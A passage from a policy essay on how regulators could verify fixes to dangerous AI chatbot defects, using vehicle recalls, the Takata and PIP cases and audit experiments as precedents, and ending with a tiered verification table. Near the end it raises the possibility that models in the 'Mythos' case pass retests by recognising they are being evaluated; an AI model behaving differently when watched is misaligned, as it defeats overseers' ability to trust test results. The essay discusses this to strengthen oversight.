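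An outside check need not cost much if the evaluator doesn't repeat the developer's whole test. Suppose the developer has run 475,000 questions and found that the original fault affected answers about children whose weight the user gave in pounds. An outside pharmacist could write 300 new questions of that kind and judge the answers in ten hours, at two minutes each. If no answer was dangerous, the failure rate for such questions would probably be below 1%. The evaluator should also examine how the developer scored its larger test, and would need more time if the fault had no known trigger. Even then, the cost would be small for any company whose chatbot answers a million medical questions a day.

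Finding people to verify fixes is harder. According to Consumer Reports, NHTSA's recall office had eight staff at the time of the 2018 audit. It was overseeing an average of 277 new passenger vehicle recalls a year. Gailmard and colleagues report that the US AI Safety Institute had a $10 million budget for 2024, when Amazon's investment in Anthropic alone was $4 billion. A regulator with so few specialists can't retest every patch, but random audits could make developers' own reports more reliable. If it audited 10% of cases, a developer that closed 12 a year would have a 72% chance of facing at least one audit (1 − 0.9^12). The transport auditors cite the railway regulator as a precedent, since it regularly audits the safety data that railways report and has found that their reporting improved.

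Capture is the most serious objection, because a checker that serves the developer's interests can do more harm than no checker by officially approving a bad fix. This can happen even if the checker isn't corrupt. NHTSA closed its first inquiry into the scope of the Takata airbag recalls in May 2010, relying on Takata's explanation that the fault affected a limited number of inflators sold only to Honda. Takata later pleaded guilty to fraud over falsified test data it had given to carmakers, and by 2018 the recalls covered about 37 million vehicles.

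Another danger arises when the company being checked pays the verifier. The German company TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, certified the quality system of the French breast implant maker PIP from 1997, and PIP paid for the assessments. In 2010 French government inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone. EU rules now require notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device makers. An AI evaluator could similarly draw, without warning, a random sample of recent answers from the developer's logs.

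An experiment in India suggests that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can make audits more accurate. Industrial plants in Gujarat normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and her colleagues randomly selected some plants for a different system, in which auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered most. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, with the regulator choosing the evaluator for each serious case.

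### Can an urgent patch go out first?

Outside checking takes time. The transport department's inspector general found that NHTSA had missed its own deadlines for all five types of investigation examined, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Department of Transportation Inspector General Audit of NHTSA Office of Defects Investigation*. If AI patches had to wait for such an agency, people would be hurt while a repair was ready but not in use. An obvious way to avoid this delay is to release the patch first and verify it afterwards.

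This is right about the patch but can be wrong about the restriction that came before it. Suppose the dose chatbot would poison two people a day without any remedy, and an outside check takes 30 days. If no restriction is possible, holding back the patch until the check is done would mean 60 poisonings. Releasing it without waiting would reduce that to six if the patch removes 90% of the harm, or to 42 if it removes only 30%.

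Suppose the company already sends questions about doses to a pharmacist, which stops 90% of the harm. If it keeps that restriction during the check, there will be six poisonings. Lifting it because the patch is ready would result in six if the patch is good but 42 if it is weak. The company would therefore risk another 36 poisonings to restore the service a month sooner. It can still install the patch at once while keeping the restriction, and the patch may also help with questions that the restriction misses.

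The larger problem is that regulators can take a long time to check a fix after its release. NHTSA opened its query into Waymo's school bus remedy almost a year after Waymo had installed it, and its query into Ford's cameras two years after the recall. It opened its Tesla query within five months but still hasn't published a result. Once a supplier has released a patch and reported it as complete, nobody is in a hurry to check whether it worked.

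A deadline for the outside check would help if missing it had a consequence. For a defect that could kill, any restriction on the function should stay until the check is complete. If the function wasn't restricted and the check isn't complete within 30 days, the developer should have to restrict it or roll back to a safer version, if there is one. The developer would then have a strong reason to hand over its records promptly. If the checker causes the delay, the regulator could let the developer restore the function for a small share of users while someone reads a large sample of the system's answers.

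### Who may close a case

Regulators sometimes close a case without deciding whether the fix worked. In April 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation of a Tesla feature that lets owners move their cars remotely. Tesla had released several updates to improve obstacle detection, and NHTSA found that incidents were too rare and too minor to justify more work, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Electrek reported that NHTSA said closing the case did not rule out a defect and that it could act again. Closing such cases is a sensible use of a small staff, but the public may assume the updates passed a test. An AI regulator should record each closed case as either "fix verified" or "not pursued".

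The proposal below divides the work of verification by the same three levels of harm as the thresholds for a first response. Its time periods are starting points, and a regulator should lengthen them for a service with few users.

| Plausible harm | Who checks | Who may close the case | Evidence required | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, serious injury or an attack on other people's computer systems | The developer, then a public institute or an evaluator chosen by the regulator | The regulator | A pass on new tests, with the mark set beforehand, and three months of failure rates from real use | One confirmed repeat of the fault |
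| Financial loss, exposure of private data or a treatable injury | The developer, then an evaluator paid from a common fund | The evaluator, subject to random audits by the regulator | The developer's full test record, a sample of answers scored again, and one month of failure rates | Several independent reports of the same fault, or a rate above the stated limit |
| Errors that users notice and can easily undo | The developer | The developer | A recorded comparison of the old and new versions | A rate that rises back towards the old one |

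Under this scheme, the UK institute's replay would not be enough to close the Mythos case as "fix verified". The possible harm puts the case in the top row, and the improvement may depend on the newer models recognising that they are being tested. The regulator would need evidence from conditions that a model can't easily tell from ordinary work. Until then, the case should stay open and developers should keep their cyber safeguards on.

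No US agency has this role for chatbots, so the arrangement in the top row can't work there without a new law. In Europe, national authorities could take it on for high-risk systems and the European Commission for general-purpose models. Meanwhile, a hospital or another large deployer can write part of the scheme into its contract by requiring an outside check of any fix for a dangerous defect and reserving the right to keep the function off until it has seen the result.

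Anyone who has been harmed, or who keeps records as Austin's schools do, should be able to ask the regulator to reopen a closed case. The regulator should answer within ten working days when lives may be at risk. If it refuses, it should publish its reason. NHTSA never published one after its own inspectors found six bad axles in 22 repaired vehicles.
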